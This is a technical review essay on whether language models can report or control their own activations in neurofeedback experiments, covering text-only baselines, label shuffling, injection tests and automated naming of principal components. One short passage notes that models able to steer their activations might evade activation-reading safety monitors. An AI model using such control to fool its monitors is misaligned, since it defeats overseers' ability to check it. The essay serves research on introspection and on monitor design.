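Ji-An and colleagues compared the probe with the principal components to separate two influences on reporting and control, an axis's semantic interpretability and the amount of variance it explains. The conference version presents the probe and the components as representative examples of "semantically interpretable and variance-explaining axes, respectively".

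If some components have clear meanings, this design can't fully separate the effect of variance from the effect of meaning. Suppose component 2 tracks sentence length and component 512 has no clear meaning. A model might then do better on component 2 because it has more variance, because length is an easy pattern to spot, or both. Attributing the difference to variance requires assuming that early and late components are about equally meaningful, and low overlap with a morality probe can't establish that. The probe's advantage over the components is easier to interpret. Morality comes up often in the models' training data, so it is not surprising that they pick it up from a few examples. But the advantage only shows that one familiar concept is easier to report than seven other directions, some of which may also have meanings.

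Critics think the team had a more ambitious purpose in using the late components. Singh and colleagues write that the team examined them "on the grounds that these lack clear semantic content", and compare this to their own method of randomly relabelling the sentences. On that reading, the team used component 512 to prevent a model from inferring the label from the sentence.

The paper's stated reason for choosing principal components is to study the effect of variance, so the critics' description goes somewhat beyond it. But Ji-An and colleagues do draw the kind of conclusion the stronger assumption would support. They write that accurate reporting requires the model to monitor its activations internally. In the conference version they add that because the labels come from internal states rather than an outside source, models can't rely on patterns memorised from training data and must use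 mechanisms that monitor those states.

That argument relies on the researchers having computed each label from an activation, which isn't enough to support it. The activation is the model's response to a sentence that other people can read. This matters most clearly for the morality probe, whose labels correlate with the dataset's own moral labels, as Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge. A reader who had never seen an activation could therefore predict many of them. To rule out this explanation for the principal components, one would have to show that readers can't predict their labels from the text.

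Models reported most accurately on the axis with the most obvious meaning and least accurately on the late components. This is roughly what one would expect if they were answering from the text, but a model that could read its own activations might produce the same ranking, since clear concepts could also be easier to monitor. The ranking therefore doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, and neither does above-chance accuracy on a late component unless someone has checked how well a text-only predictor does on the same examples.

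A similar doubt applies to control. When a model writes its own sentence, it can raise its score on the morality probe by writing about a kind act, and a person who had read the examples could do the same. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) lists three possible explanations for a score that moves as instructed, and this is the only one that requires no access to the model's activations. Aoki and colleagues object that the original experiments don't ensure privileged access to the quantity the model is supposed to control. Implicit control is harder to explain this way because the model doesn't choose the sentence, but its effects were also much smaller.

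In the preprint, Ji-An and colleagues are more cautious than their title suggests. They say they don't claim to have found metacognitive abilities beyond those already seen in ordinary in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They do claim that their method is precise, because the labels come from a chosen axis and researchers therefore know exactly which internal quantity they are asking about. In the conference version, they expect metacognition and in-context learning to share mechanisms, but argue that only their method separates a model's internal processes from its monitoring of them.

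They also warn that models able to shift their activations on request might evade safety monitors that read those activations. They suggest building monitors on directions that models control poorly, such as the later principal components.

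## Whether the labels can be predicted from the text alone

Each label in a neurofeedback prompt is computed from the model's activations on a sentence, so the label may be predictable from the sentence alone. If a simple program that receives only the text predicts the labels as accurately as the model does, the model's accuracy is no evidence that it monitors its own activations.

### Comparing the model with an outsider

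Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, build this comparison into their definition of introspection. A process counts as introspection if it gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less, and without special knowledge of the situation. They call this advantage privileged self-access.

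*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, had proposed a looser, "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. Song and colleagues object with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer just as well.

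Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the setting was. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the prompt and the sentence, and neither group did better than guessing.

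Other researchers use another language model as the outsider. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* defines privileged access as an advantage over a second model with equivalent training and computing resources that can see the first model's inputs and outputs. *Looking Inward* reports that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models predicted their own behaviour better than a different model trained on records of that behaviour. This is evidence of privileged access to behavioural tendencies, but it doesn't establish whether a model can report its score on component 512.

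In a footnote, Song and colleagues say they think a model's shortcut to the value of a single neuron would not intuitively count as introspection, plausibly because the state is too "low level", and they are willing to amend the definition to exclude such cases. This makes late components a difficult case, because a component with no meaning looks much like a low-level state. The less meaning a component has, the harder it is to explain a correct report by the text, but the less clear it is that the report counts as introspection.

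### A probe that receives only the words

Singh and colleagues used one of the simplest text-only predictors available, a linear probe on the average of a sentence's layer-0 embeddings, which are the token vectors before any layer has run. In Llama models these embeddings contain no information about position, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average. The label the probe must predict comes from a later layer, where the model has already processed the whole sentence, including its word order.

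They fitted the morality probe and the components on 900 scenarios from ETHICS and kept a separate 600 for the tests. For each run, they drew 500 of the 600 and sorted the scores on an axis into two clusters, which became the labels. The model then received 0 to 499 labelled examples and predicted the labels of the remaining sentences. They did 100 runs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 50 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Because the two clusters can differ in size, the benchmark is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the larger cluster. They trained the layer-0 probes on 100, 200, 300 or 400 sentences from the same draws.

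The probes matched or exceeded the model's own accuracy on the first component. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they predicted the labels almost perfectly. Averaging 20 embeddings and applying a trained probe takes about 90,000 arithmetic operations, while Llama-3.1-8B needs about 320 billion to process a 20-token sentence. The model has therefore not shown, by the standard of Song and colleagues, any advantage over a third party.

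A defender of the original experiments could correctly reply that two predictors can be equally accurate and work in completely different ways. Singh and colleagues claim only that the published results don't require privileged access, not that every version of the task would fail.

A bigger limitation is that they show results only for component 1 and say the others are similar. Component 1 is the least interesting case because, in a sentence average, it may track little besides length, which the average embedding can reveal in the same way if it includes the start token. The argument from empty directions depends on components like 128 and 512. "Similar" could mean that the probe predicts those labels well, or that the probe and the model are both barely above chance. Only the first would show that the late components have content a reader can recover from the text.

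When a probe with no information about word order succeeds, the words are clearly enough to predict the label. Its failure wouldn't show that the text is insufficient, though, because a stronger predictor, such as a second language model that receives the full sentence, might still succeed. So even a poor result on component 512 wouldn't establish privileged access.

Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment that didn't use components. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models a false claim, such as that a manufacturer other than Nissan made a Nissan car, and measured how strongly the true and false answers showed up in the activations. They sorted each measurement into one of three levels and asked the models to predict the level from examples. Singh and colleagues trained probes on the layer-0 embeddings of just two names, either the subject and the false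 answer or the true and false answers. The table gives the accuracies, with a range where the two versions of the probe differed.

| Model | Answer measured | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of probes on two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | true | 46% | 49–50% |
| Llama 3 70B | false | 54% | 55–57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | true | 48% | 55–57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | false | 42% | 48–50% |

The comparison wasn't equal, since the probes trained on 450 cases and the models had 30 examples in the prompt. But the probes had no access to the question or any indication that there was a conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes picked up something as simple as how often each name appears in ordinary text.

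### Shuffling the labels

In their other control, Singh and colleagues tried to remove the help the text gives by randomly permuting the moral labels of the training sentences before training the morality probe. The new probe no longer separates acceptable from unacceptable conduct, but it is still a fixed direction on which every sentence has a definite score, so a model with full access to its activations could in principle predict the labels perfectly.

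Llama-3.1-8B predicted the labels from the original probe with accuracy well above chance, but on the shuffled version its accuracy fell close to the majority-class baseline. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-7B-1M, a model that accepts very long prompts, gave similar results.

Singh and colleagues prefer this to using late components because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and the sentences by construction, so nobody has to assume that component 512 has no meaning. (It removes the intended meaning but doesn't guarantee that no other property of the text happens to correlate with the new direction.)

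The original setup had fewer sentences than dimensions, so at a reviewer's suggestion Singh and colleagues repeated the shuffling experiment with more sentences. They used only Qwen-2.5-7B-1M because the prompts were too long for the Llama models. Accuracy was again high on the original labels and low on the shuffled ones. The rerun covered the morality probe and its shuffled counterpart but not the components.

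### What shuffling does to the variance

Shuffling may remove variance as well as meaning, and the lost variance could account for some of the drop from the original probe to the shuffled one. The calculation below is not from Singh and colleagues, and it is exact only for a probe fitted by least squares.

Let $y$ be the list of shuffled labels for $n$ training sentences, after centring. For each component $j$, let $u_j$ be the list of the sentences' scores on that component, rescaled to length 1. The scores that the fitted probe gives to the training sentences are then

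$$\hat{y} = \sum_j (u_j \cdot y)\,u_j$$

The lists $u_j$ are at right angles to one another, so component $j$ contributes $(u_j \cdot y)^2$ to the sum of squares of these scores. Averaged over all possible shuffles, this is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u_j \cdot y)^2\big] = \frac{\lVert y\rVert^2}{n-1}$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ has dropped out, so components 1 and 899 contribute equally, however different their variances are. This requires much larger probe weights on the late components. A component with a thousandth of another's variance typically has a weight about 32 times as large.

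With 900 sentences there are at most 899 components, so the first 32 account for only $32/899$, or about 4%, of the variance of the training scores. The labels in the prompt come from new sentences, where the share is probably a little higher, because components fitted to a small sample partly capture noise that doesn't recur. If everything after component 32 were pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, the first 32 would account for about 12% of the variance on new sentences.

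Now imagine a model with excellent introspection over a limited range. It reads its scores on the first 32 components perfectly, knows exactly how the probe weights them, and has no access to the rest. If the scores are bell-shaped and the two labels are equally common, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{q}}{\pi}$$

where $q$ is the share of the variance that it can read. With $q$ at 4% this is about 56%, and with $q$ at 12% it is about 61%. A model that had to infer the weights from a few hundred examples would do worse. So a model with real but limited privileged access would also fall close to the baseline.

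The drop therefore has two possible explanations. The model may have been using the moral content of the sentences, and shuffling took that away. Or the model may be worse at reporting low-variance directions, and shuffling moved most of the score onto them. Ji-An and colleagues had already found lower accuracy on late components. Testing a random direction with the same variance as the original probe would help to separate the two explanations.

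The rerun with more sentences than dimensions (3,584 in Qwen-2.5-7B) doesn't help here, because the first 32 components then account for only 0.9% of the variance of the fitted scores.

Singh and colleagues used logistic regression rather than least squares. With no penalty on large weights and far more dimensions than sentences, the two methods usually find similar directions, so the argument should roughly carry over. A penalty changes things. In the least-squares version, a penalty of strength $\kappa$ makes component $j$'s expected contribution proportional to

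$$\left(\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + \kappa}\right)^2$$

All the contributions are equal when $\kappa$ is zero. When $\kappa$ is large, they are nearly proportional to $\lambda_j^2$, so the first few components dominate. A penalised logistic regression behaves in much the same way. Singh and colleagues don't state what penalty they used, but their result is some evidence against a heavy one. A heavily penalised probe would point mostly along the first few components, so its labels would resemble the labels from those components. Models predict those labels fairly well, so their accuracy on the probe's labels shouldn't have collapsed.

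The layer-0 probes seem to be stronger evidence than the other control. They show directly that the words are enough for component 1, without any assumption about variance.

### One sentence and fifty scores

The text can also help in the control tasks, most obviously when the model writes its own sentence. Aoki and colleagues point out that the text may help even in implicit control, where the researchers supply the sentence. After reading the labelled examples, the model may plan a sentence that fits the requested label, and its activations could reflect that plan even while the researchers replace its words with their own.

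Aoki and colleagues removed the examples. They tell the model to maximise a score while repeating one fixed sentence, and give no hint of how they compute the score. On each of 50 turns, the model repeats the sentence and receives a score from 0 to 100. The score comes from a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. In some sessions a high score rewards one end of the probe, in others the opposite end, and in a third set the scores are random. The targets are therefore supervised directions with clear meanings, and the hidden scoring rule conceals them from an observer. The experiment doesn't test whether models can control principal components.

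The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, Qwen3-8B and 32B, three datasets of about 250 fixed sentences each, and five layers per model. The models also classified the sentence themselves, for instance as positive or negative. This gave 120 tests of whether the final result was higher when the score rewarded it than when the score rewarded its opposite. After correction for multiple testing, 45 were significant, 24 on the probe's output and 21 on the model's classification. All the effects were smaller than 0.5 standard deviations, or the equivalent for proportions.

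Forty-five successes out of 120 is far more than chance would produce, but they were spread unevenly across datasets and models. The sentiment dataset accounted for 24 of them, and Qwen3-8B for 19, while Qwen3-32B had only 6. The tests were also one-sided, so the count of successes leaves out movement in the wrong direction. In at least 11 of the 60 tests on probe output, the p-value was above 0.995, meaning that the activations clearly moved the wrong way, which shouldn't happen if the model had learned to control its score.

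The scores the model reads might explain some of these effects. If the probe rates a sentence as 70% positive, the model reads a score of 70 when the researchers reward positivity and 30 when they reward negativity. Fifty high scores in a row are positive text, which might by itself make the model's activations more positive. The cluster of significant results in the sentiment dataset fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

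Telling the models that the score came from a probe on their activations didn't help. The number of significant tests fell from 45 to 38.

Aoki and colleagues designed the task so that success would be evidence of privileged control, but they say that failure doesn't show that a model lacks it. A model might be able to control its activations but fail to work out from 50 numbers what to do with them.

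### Letting another model write the sentences

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* tests whether a model can control its own activations better than an outsider can. Unlike the fixed-sentence experiment, it includes principal components. One model, the writer, composes sentences and receives a score after each. The score comes from the activations of the subject, which processes the sentences and is either the writer itself or a different model. If a model can use access to its own activations to choose better sentences, it should move its own score further than an equally capable outsider can.

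Of the 42 scores, 12 were based on principal components. For these 12, the researchers drew random directions from the span of components ranked roughly 20 to 200, 200 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 3,000, which avoids relying on any single late component. They scaled the scores so that the middle 98% of reference sentences covered 100 points.

Five models each played both roles. When they wrote for themselves, Gemma-4-31B moved its scores by 24 points after 20 turns and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while the other three stayed within a point of zero. To judge whether 24 points was more than an outsider would manage, the researchers fitted a simple model to the pairs in which writer and subject differed:

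$$\text{effect of writer } W \text{ on subject } S \approx m + a_W + b_S$$

Here $m$ is the average effect, $a_W$ is the writer's skill at the game, and $b_S$ is how easily any writer can move the subject's scores. The fit predicted how well Gemma and Qwen moved their own scores, and no model had a significant advantage as its own writer. Writers could therefore produce the large movements using only the sentences and the scores.

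The researchers also ran a version with a fixed sentence, so a model could move the score only by processing the same words differently. Seven of ten models showed no control. The other three, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, scored up to 2 points higher when asked for a high score than when asked for a low one. This effect is tiny, but it is better evidence of control than the patchy results from Aoki and colleagues, because the researchers subtracted the effect of random scores and compared opposite instructions for the same score. The figures are averages over all 42 scores, so they don't show how much the later components contributed.

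### Changing the activation but not the text

All of these controls are meant to keep the text from revealing the answer. Changing the activations while leaving the text alone is a more direct approach. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their minds. On some trials he added a vector for a concept to the model's activations, then asked whether the model noticed anything. Some models detected the injections at a rate well above their false-alarm rate. No one could have detected them by reading the prompt, because the prompt doesn't contain the injection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) treats the experiment as a demonstration of privileged access, and Singh and colleagues agree that it meets that condition by design.

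Singh and colleagues doubt that the models were detecting the injection itself. An injected vector makes the model's state unusual, and a model might report an injection whenever anything seems odd. So they added trials in which they insisted in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept but left its activations unchanged. When Gemma-3-27B could answer only "injected" or "not injected", it reported an injection on none of the ordinary trials, 11% of those with a real injection, and 48.5% of those with a manipulated prompt. Llama-3.1-70B could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated. With one wording of the instructions, it answered "injection" on 40% of the real injections and "prompt manipulation" on 38%.

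These were open models, since outsiders can't alter the activations of the Claude models Lindsey used. Claude might do better. Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection in the strong sense. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activation vector is unusually long could detect many injections, but few people would call that self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model has a representation about its own states, and they admit they have no direct test for one.

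Interventions can also show whether a model's accurate reports depend on the quantity it is reporting. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to report internal values, such as a single neuron's activation at a given word. The reports were accurate on new text, but the researchers then replaced the neuron's value with a random one while the model was running. For neurons in late layers, away from the end of the text, the reports stopped tracking the value altogether. The models had learned to predict the neuron's value from cues that usually go with it, a problem the researchers call causal bypass.

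When Tang and colleagues included such replacements in the training, the reports followed the altered values much better, although the skill didn't transfer to neurons or layers left out of the training. They take no position on whether models have privileged access without fine-tuning. A similar intervention could test reports on a principal component. The researcher would shift a sentence's score on component 512 past the threshold without changing the words, then ask the model for the label. A model answering from the text alone would give the same answer as before.

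## Attempts to name the components, and how far a name can be trusted

A good description of a component lets people predict from the text alone which sentences will score high on it. If "mentions money" reliably picks out the sentences that score high on component 128, anyone who knows the description can label new sentences, so a model that labels them correctly hasn't shown that it can read its own activations. Researchers now mostly use language models to write these descriptions, because there are thousands of directions, too many to describe by hand.

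### How a language model names a direction

OpenAI researchers published the standard method, automated interpretation, in 2023. They designed it for single neurons, but it works for any direction:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record the score of every token.
2. Give a few of the highest-scoring passages, with their scores, to a language model and ask it for a short description of what they have in common.
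3. Give the description to a language model that hasn't seen the scores, and ask it to predict the scores in other passages.
4. Compare the predictions with the actual scores.

If the description is "legal terms", a sensible prediction for "the judge read the contract" might be 0, 9, 0, 0, 7. In the original version, the direction's interpretability score is the correlation between predicted and actual values.

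Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute, so newer versions of the test usually use yes-or-no judgments. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) have GPT-4o-mini describe each direction from up to 15 of its top passages. A separate copy of the model then uses the description to judge which of 100 sequences activate the direction, when half of them do. The score is the share it gets right, so guessing earns about 0.5.

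An interpretable direction may get a low score because its description is poor. In 2023, researchers ran the OpenAI method on Pythia-70M, and GPT-4's description of one direction, which was about dollar signs, scored only 0.38. That description was too narrow. In a passage with prices in pounds, euros and dollars, the direction's value was 5.5 at the pound sign, 3.7 at the euro sign, 4.9 at the dollar sign and zero at the other 11 tokens. A prediction of "dollar signs only" correlates with those values at about 0.55, and a prediction of "currency symbols" at about 0.98.

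A high score can mislead too, depending on how the researchers choose the test passages. Suppose that a direction averages 10 in passages full of numbers and 0 in all others, and that its value also varies from word to word with a standard deviation of 3, for reasons nobody understands. The description "numbers" leads to a prediction of 10 for every word in the first kind of passage and 0 for every word in the second. If the test uses equally many of each, the correlation is

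$$r = \sqrt{\frac{25}{25+9}} \approx 0.86$$

although the description explains none of the variation within a passage. The Pythia researchers ran into this problem in the residual stream. When they mixed top-scoring and random passages, the directions they had learned with a sparse autoencoder scored no better than single entries of the activation vector. When they scored the two kinds of passage separately, the learned directions came out ahead on both.

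This is a flaw for someone who wants to know how the model processes each word, and 0.86 is far too high for that purpose. In the neurofeedback experiments, the label depends on a sentence's average activation, so a description only needs to predict that average.

The neurofeedback labels are harder to predict from a description for another reason. Ji-An and colleagues split the sentences at the median, while automated interpretation starts from the highest-scoring ones. If a description identifies the top 5% of sentences perfectly but doesn't help with the rest, someone who answers "1" for the top 5% and "0" for the others gets 55% of the labels right, barely better than chance. A component's name can therefore be accurate without being much help in predicting its labels.

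### Thirty components out of 2,048

The Pythia-70M researchers also tested principal components directly. They used the feed-forward part of layer 1, which has 2,048 neurons and so 2,048 components. They fitted the components on about a million activation vectors, so their axes are far better determined than axes from 600 sentences. They then took 64-token passages from 50,000 web pages. For each direction, GPT-4 wrote a description from five of the 20 highest-scoring passages, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the direction's values in five other high-scoring passages and five random ones.

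Roughly the first 30 components were highly interpretable. The later components and the directions from independent component analysis were not noticeably more interpretable than single neurons. The sparse autoencoder's directions were more interpretable than both the neurons and a set of random directions.

The drop after component 30 seems to support the assumption that later components have no clear meaning, but only for components 31 to 150 at most. The researchers scored just 40 to 150 directions per method because each one was expensive to score, and they took the principal components in order from the top. They left at least 1,898 components unscored, including component 512.

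In this comparison, principal component analysis offered no advantage over reading the neurons directly after the first 30 or so components. This doesn't show that the later components are meaningless, because some neurons have clear descriptions and others have partial ones.

Principal components may also be at a disadvantage in this kind of test because GPT-4 saw only passages from the high end of each component, and components also have a low end. If past-tense texts score high and texts about money score low, as in the earlier example, a description based on the top passages would mention the past tense but leave the low scores unexplained. A sparse autoencoder avoids this problem because its directions are active at only one end, and a threshold sets weak values to zero. The threshold doesn't seem to account for all of the autoencoder's advantage, since its directions still did better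 without it, and random directions barely improved when the researchers added a threshold to them. But the researchers don't report trying a threshold on principal components.

The models in the neurofeedback experiments have between 14 and 1,000 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. Those experiments also used averages over sentences, whereas the test used single tokens. It's hard to say whether the cut-off near 30 would move up or down in a larger model.

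Newer experiments don't extend the count to later components. Korznikov and colleagues compare sparse autoencoders with random baselines and leave out principal components. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports results for each component separately, but only for the first seven, and it measures decodability.

Researchers tested whether a model's activations reveal that it saw a passage during training. They took 250 Wikipedia passages, half old enough to be in the training data and half too recent. Each model processed a prompt with the passage and a prompt without it, and the researchers subtracted one activation from the other at every layer. They then ran principal component analysis on these differences. To test component 5, for example, they trained a classifier to separate old passages from new ones using that component's scores at all layers. In the table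 of results, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The first component was the worst of the seven in Mistral and the best in Llama, so variance is a poor guide to decodability even among the highest-variance components. The classifier may partly be detecting how recent the subject matter is, since the two groups of passages come from different years. That would change which property the components reveal, but they would still reveal one. Seven components are too few to draw conclusions about component 128 or 512.

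### First components at different depths

Yu, Xing and colleagues also tried to name the first component, without using any example texts. At the end of a language model, a matrix turns the last activation into one number per vocabulary token, and a higher number makes a token more likely to come next. Multiplying the same matrix by a direction shows which tokens the direction would promote if someone added it to the activation just before that step.

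Each layer has its own first component, and the lists differ a lot by depth.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Word fragments (layer 1) | Chinese characters, bits of code (layer 21) | "Unfortunately", "regret", "sorry" (layer 40) |
| Mistral-7B | Mostly word fragments (layer 5) | "brother", "married", "cousin" (layer 18) | "specific", "exact", "entities" (layer 28) |
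| Llama-3.1-8B | Word fragments (layer 1) | "details", "specifications" (layer 16) | Word fragments (layer 28) |

Qwen's first component would seem meaningless judged from layer 1 alone, but would seem to express regret judged from layer 40 alone. Later layers are not always easier to name, since the Llama list is clear in the middle layers and turns back into fragments near the end.

The fragments in early layers could be a product of the method. The matrix fits the activations of the final layer, and an early direction passes through dozens of layers before it gets there. Those layers may change what it does, so its list of tokens may have little to do with its effect on the output.

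Yu, Xing and colleagues suggest that the late component in Qwen reflects the model's confidence, but this is a guess based on ten tokens. They didn't check whether the component's score predicts uncertainty in new passages, and the tokens at its opposite end might suggest another name. Any direction, including a random one, has ten top tokens. Seven of the ten tokens on the Mistral list at layer 18 are family words. With a vocabulary of more than 30,000, that would be unlikely if each token made the list independently, but related words tend to have similar rows in the matrix, so they often rank high together. A fair test would produce the same kind of list for a few hundred random directions and count how many look equally coherent.

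### Names that need several axes

A component may be hard to name because it is only part of something that has a name. Zhao and Thrampoulidis tested this on more realistic text than their sentences about organisms. They took 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and built a table showing which words can follow which contexts. They did the same for a set of Wikipedia articles, then used singular value decomposition to get a ranked list of dimensions for each table.

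Single dimensions often had no interpretable meaning, so the researchers grouped the words by the signs of their scores on the first five to seven dimensions, which allows 32 to 128 groups. In the children's stories, some groups consisted of past-tense verbs, present-tense verbs, prepositions or proper names. In the Wikipedia text, there were groups for months, numbers and units of measurement. The researchers also found meaningful groups in the word embeddings of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

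A simple calculation shows how a group can have a name when none of its axes does. Suppose that 3% of words are past-tense verbs, and that these verbs average +1 on each of several axes with a standard deviation of 1. All other words have random signs. A past-tense verb is then positive on any one axis 84% of the time. The share of past-tense verbs among the words that are positive on all of $p$ axes is

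$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.84^{\,p}}{0.03 \times 0.84^{\,p} + 0.97 \times 0.5^{\,p}}$$

Past-tense verbs make up about 5% of the words on the positive side of one axis, 29% of the words that are positive on five axes at once, and 54% of those that are positive on all seven. Someone reading a random selection of words from the positive side of one axis would therefore have no reason to mention verbs.

In the neurofeedback experiments, a reader may therefore be able to predict a label on an axis that nobody can name. In the example, anyone who recognises a past-tense verb and knows which side of each axis such verbs usually fall on can guess its sign on each axis and be right 84% of the time. A prompt with 256 labelled sentences provides roughly that kind of information, and a model could learn from it that past-tense sentences usually get a 1.

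Zhao and Thrampoulidis judged the groups by looking at their most typical members, and didn't compare them with groups from random axes. With up to 128 groups to look through, a few would probably seem meaningful by accident. However, the same sign patterns can also be used to group contexts, and the groups of contexts matched the groups of words, which wouldn't be expected if the groups were accidental. For example, contexts ending in phrases like "want to" and "have to" shared a pattern with infinitive verbs, and contexts containing "was so" or "was very" shared one with descriptive adjectives.

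These were also leading dimensions, taken from a table of words and contexts or from word embeddings. They don't show whether the signs of components 300 to 306 in a middle layer would pick out anything.

### Names for random directions

People have been finding names for random directions since at least 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues studied image classifiers. The images that scored highest on a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those that scored highest on a single neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same in BERT, and the patterns they saw in one collection of text did not carry over to another. Automated interpretation should catch more false descriptions than a person looking at examples, because it tests each description on other passages.

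Korznikov and colleagues tested whether it can distinguish learned directions from random ones. A sparse autoencoder has encoder directions, which determine how strongly each text activates a feature, and decoder directions, from which it rebuilds the activation. In most of their experiments they used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and their autoencoders had 73,728 features.

One baseline started its decoder directions at random and kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Its features had an average interpretability score of 0.88, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. Shi and colleagues cite this 2026 result, which appears to show that random directions are as easy to name as learned ones.

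The baseline was much less random than that. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. Take a random starting direction $r$ and a feature $f$ at right angles to it. Training could move the decoder direction to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this model, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder directions, which decide which texts activate a feature, were also free to learn anything. The passages that GPT-4o-mini described were therefore the product of training.

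A better comparison is the baseline with a random encoder, where only the thresholds and the decoder were trained. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, which is four standard deviations above guessing on 100 sequences, so luck can't explain the result. Since a sizeable minority of random directions have descriptions that score well above chance, naming 30% of a model's later components doesn't by itself show that they are any more meaningful than random directions.

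But each of these names describes very little text. In the autoencoders scored for interpretability, about 160 of the 73,728 features were active at a time, so the average feature was active on only 0.2% of tokens. A description of so few tokens is almost useless for predicting which side of the median a text falls on. The result casts doubt on the idea that random directions have no interpretable meaning, but it doesn't give an outside observer a way to predict neurofeedback labels.

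Automated interpretation has more trouble detecting randomness in the model itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder using fuzzing, a test in which a language model reads a feature's description and some passages with highlighted words, then predicts whether the highlighted words activated the feature.

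In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. However, scores fell close to chance when the researchers replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise every time the word appeared, so the test can give low scores.

This is probably because a random network still preserves information about which word it received. If "however" always enters as the same vector, the activations it produces will resemble each other even after several layers of random weights, and an autoencoder can find a direction for "however". The description "the word 'however'" is then correct, but it describes something the model did not learn.

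To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature spreads its activation over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which suggests that later features respond to something broader than particular words. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and didn't rise with depth. This difference had not shown up in the interpretability scores.

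Earlier experiments were more encouraging. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2023 that the scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones. Another group found in 2024 that sparse autoencoders recovered much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think both results are compatible with theirs. They also found a clearer gap in their smallest models, and they point out that useful ideas in chess, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare or tied to single tokens, as many ideas in language are.

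Heap and colleagues say that averaged scores aren't enough to show that a model has learned interesting features, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations. Neither team concludes that sparse autoencoders find nothing. Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three types recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they explained 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. All four did best on the most common features. Rare features also tend to end up in the later principal components, so a sparse autoencoder may well miss some of what those components contain.

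Artificial data of this kind can also show whether a benchmark is reliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses data with 16,384 known features, and includes autoencoders with random weights, one with shuffled decoder directions and a perfect one that returns the correct features. A reliable benchmark must rank the perfect autoencoder first and the random and shuffled ones last. None of the published tests described here checks automated interpretation of principal components against both a perfect case and random or shuffled ones.

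The random-model results matter more for the study of what models learn than for the argument about introspection. If a direction in a random network responds to "however", researchers learn nothing from it about what training does, but an observer can still predict its score by looking for the word. Any name that predicts a direction's scores on new text counts against the claim that the direction is empty.

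### Many components, many properties

Names that fail on new text are easy to produce by accident when there are hundreds of components to try. Suppose that a researcher does without automated interpretation and compares 512 components with a fixed list of 20 properties, such as length, tense and sentiment. That makes

$$512 \times 20 = 10{,}240$$

tests. If none of the components is related to any of the properties, about 5% of the tests will still come out significant at the usual 5% level, which is 512 false findings, or one per component on average. They won't be spread evenly. If the tests are independent, a component has a $1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$ chance of at least one false finding, so about 328 of the 512 would get a name they don't deserve.

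With 600 sentences, a correlation of just 0.08 is significant at the 5% level. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then needs a p-value below about 0.000005, which requires a correlation of about 0.19.

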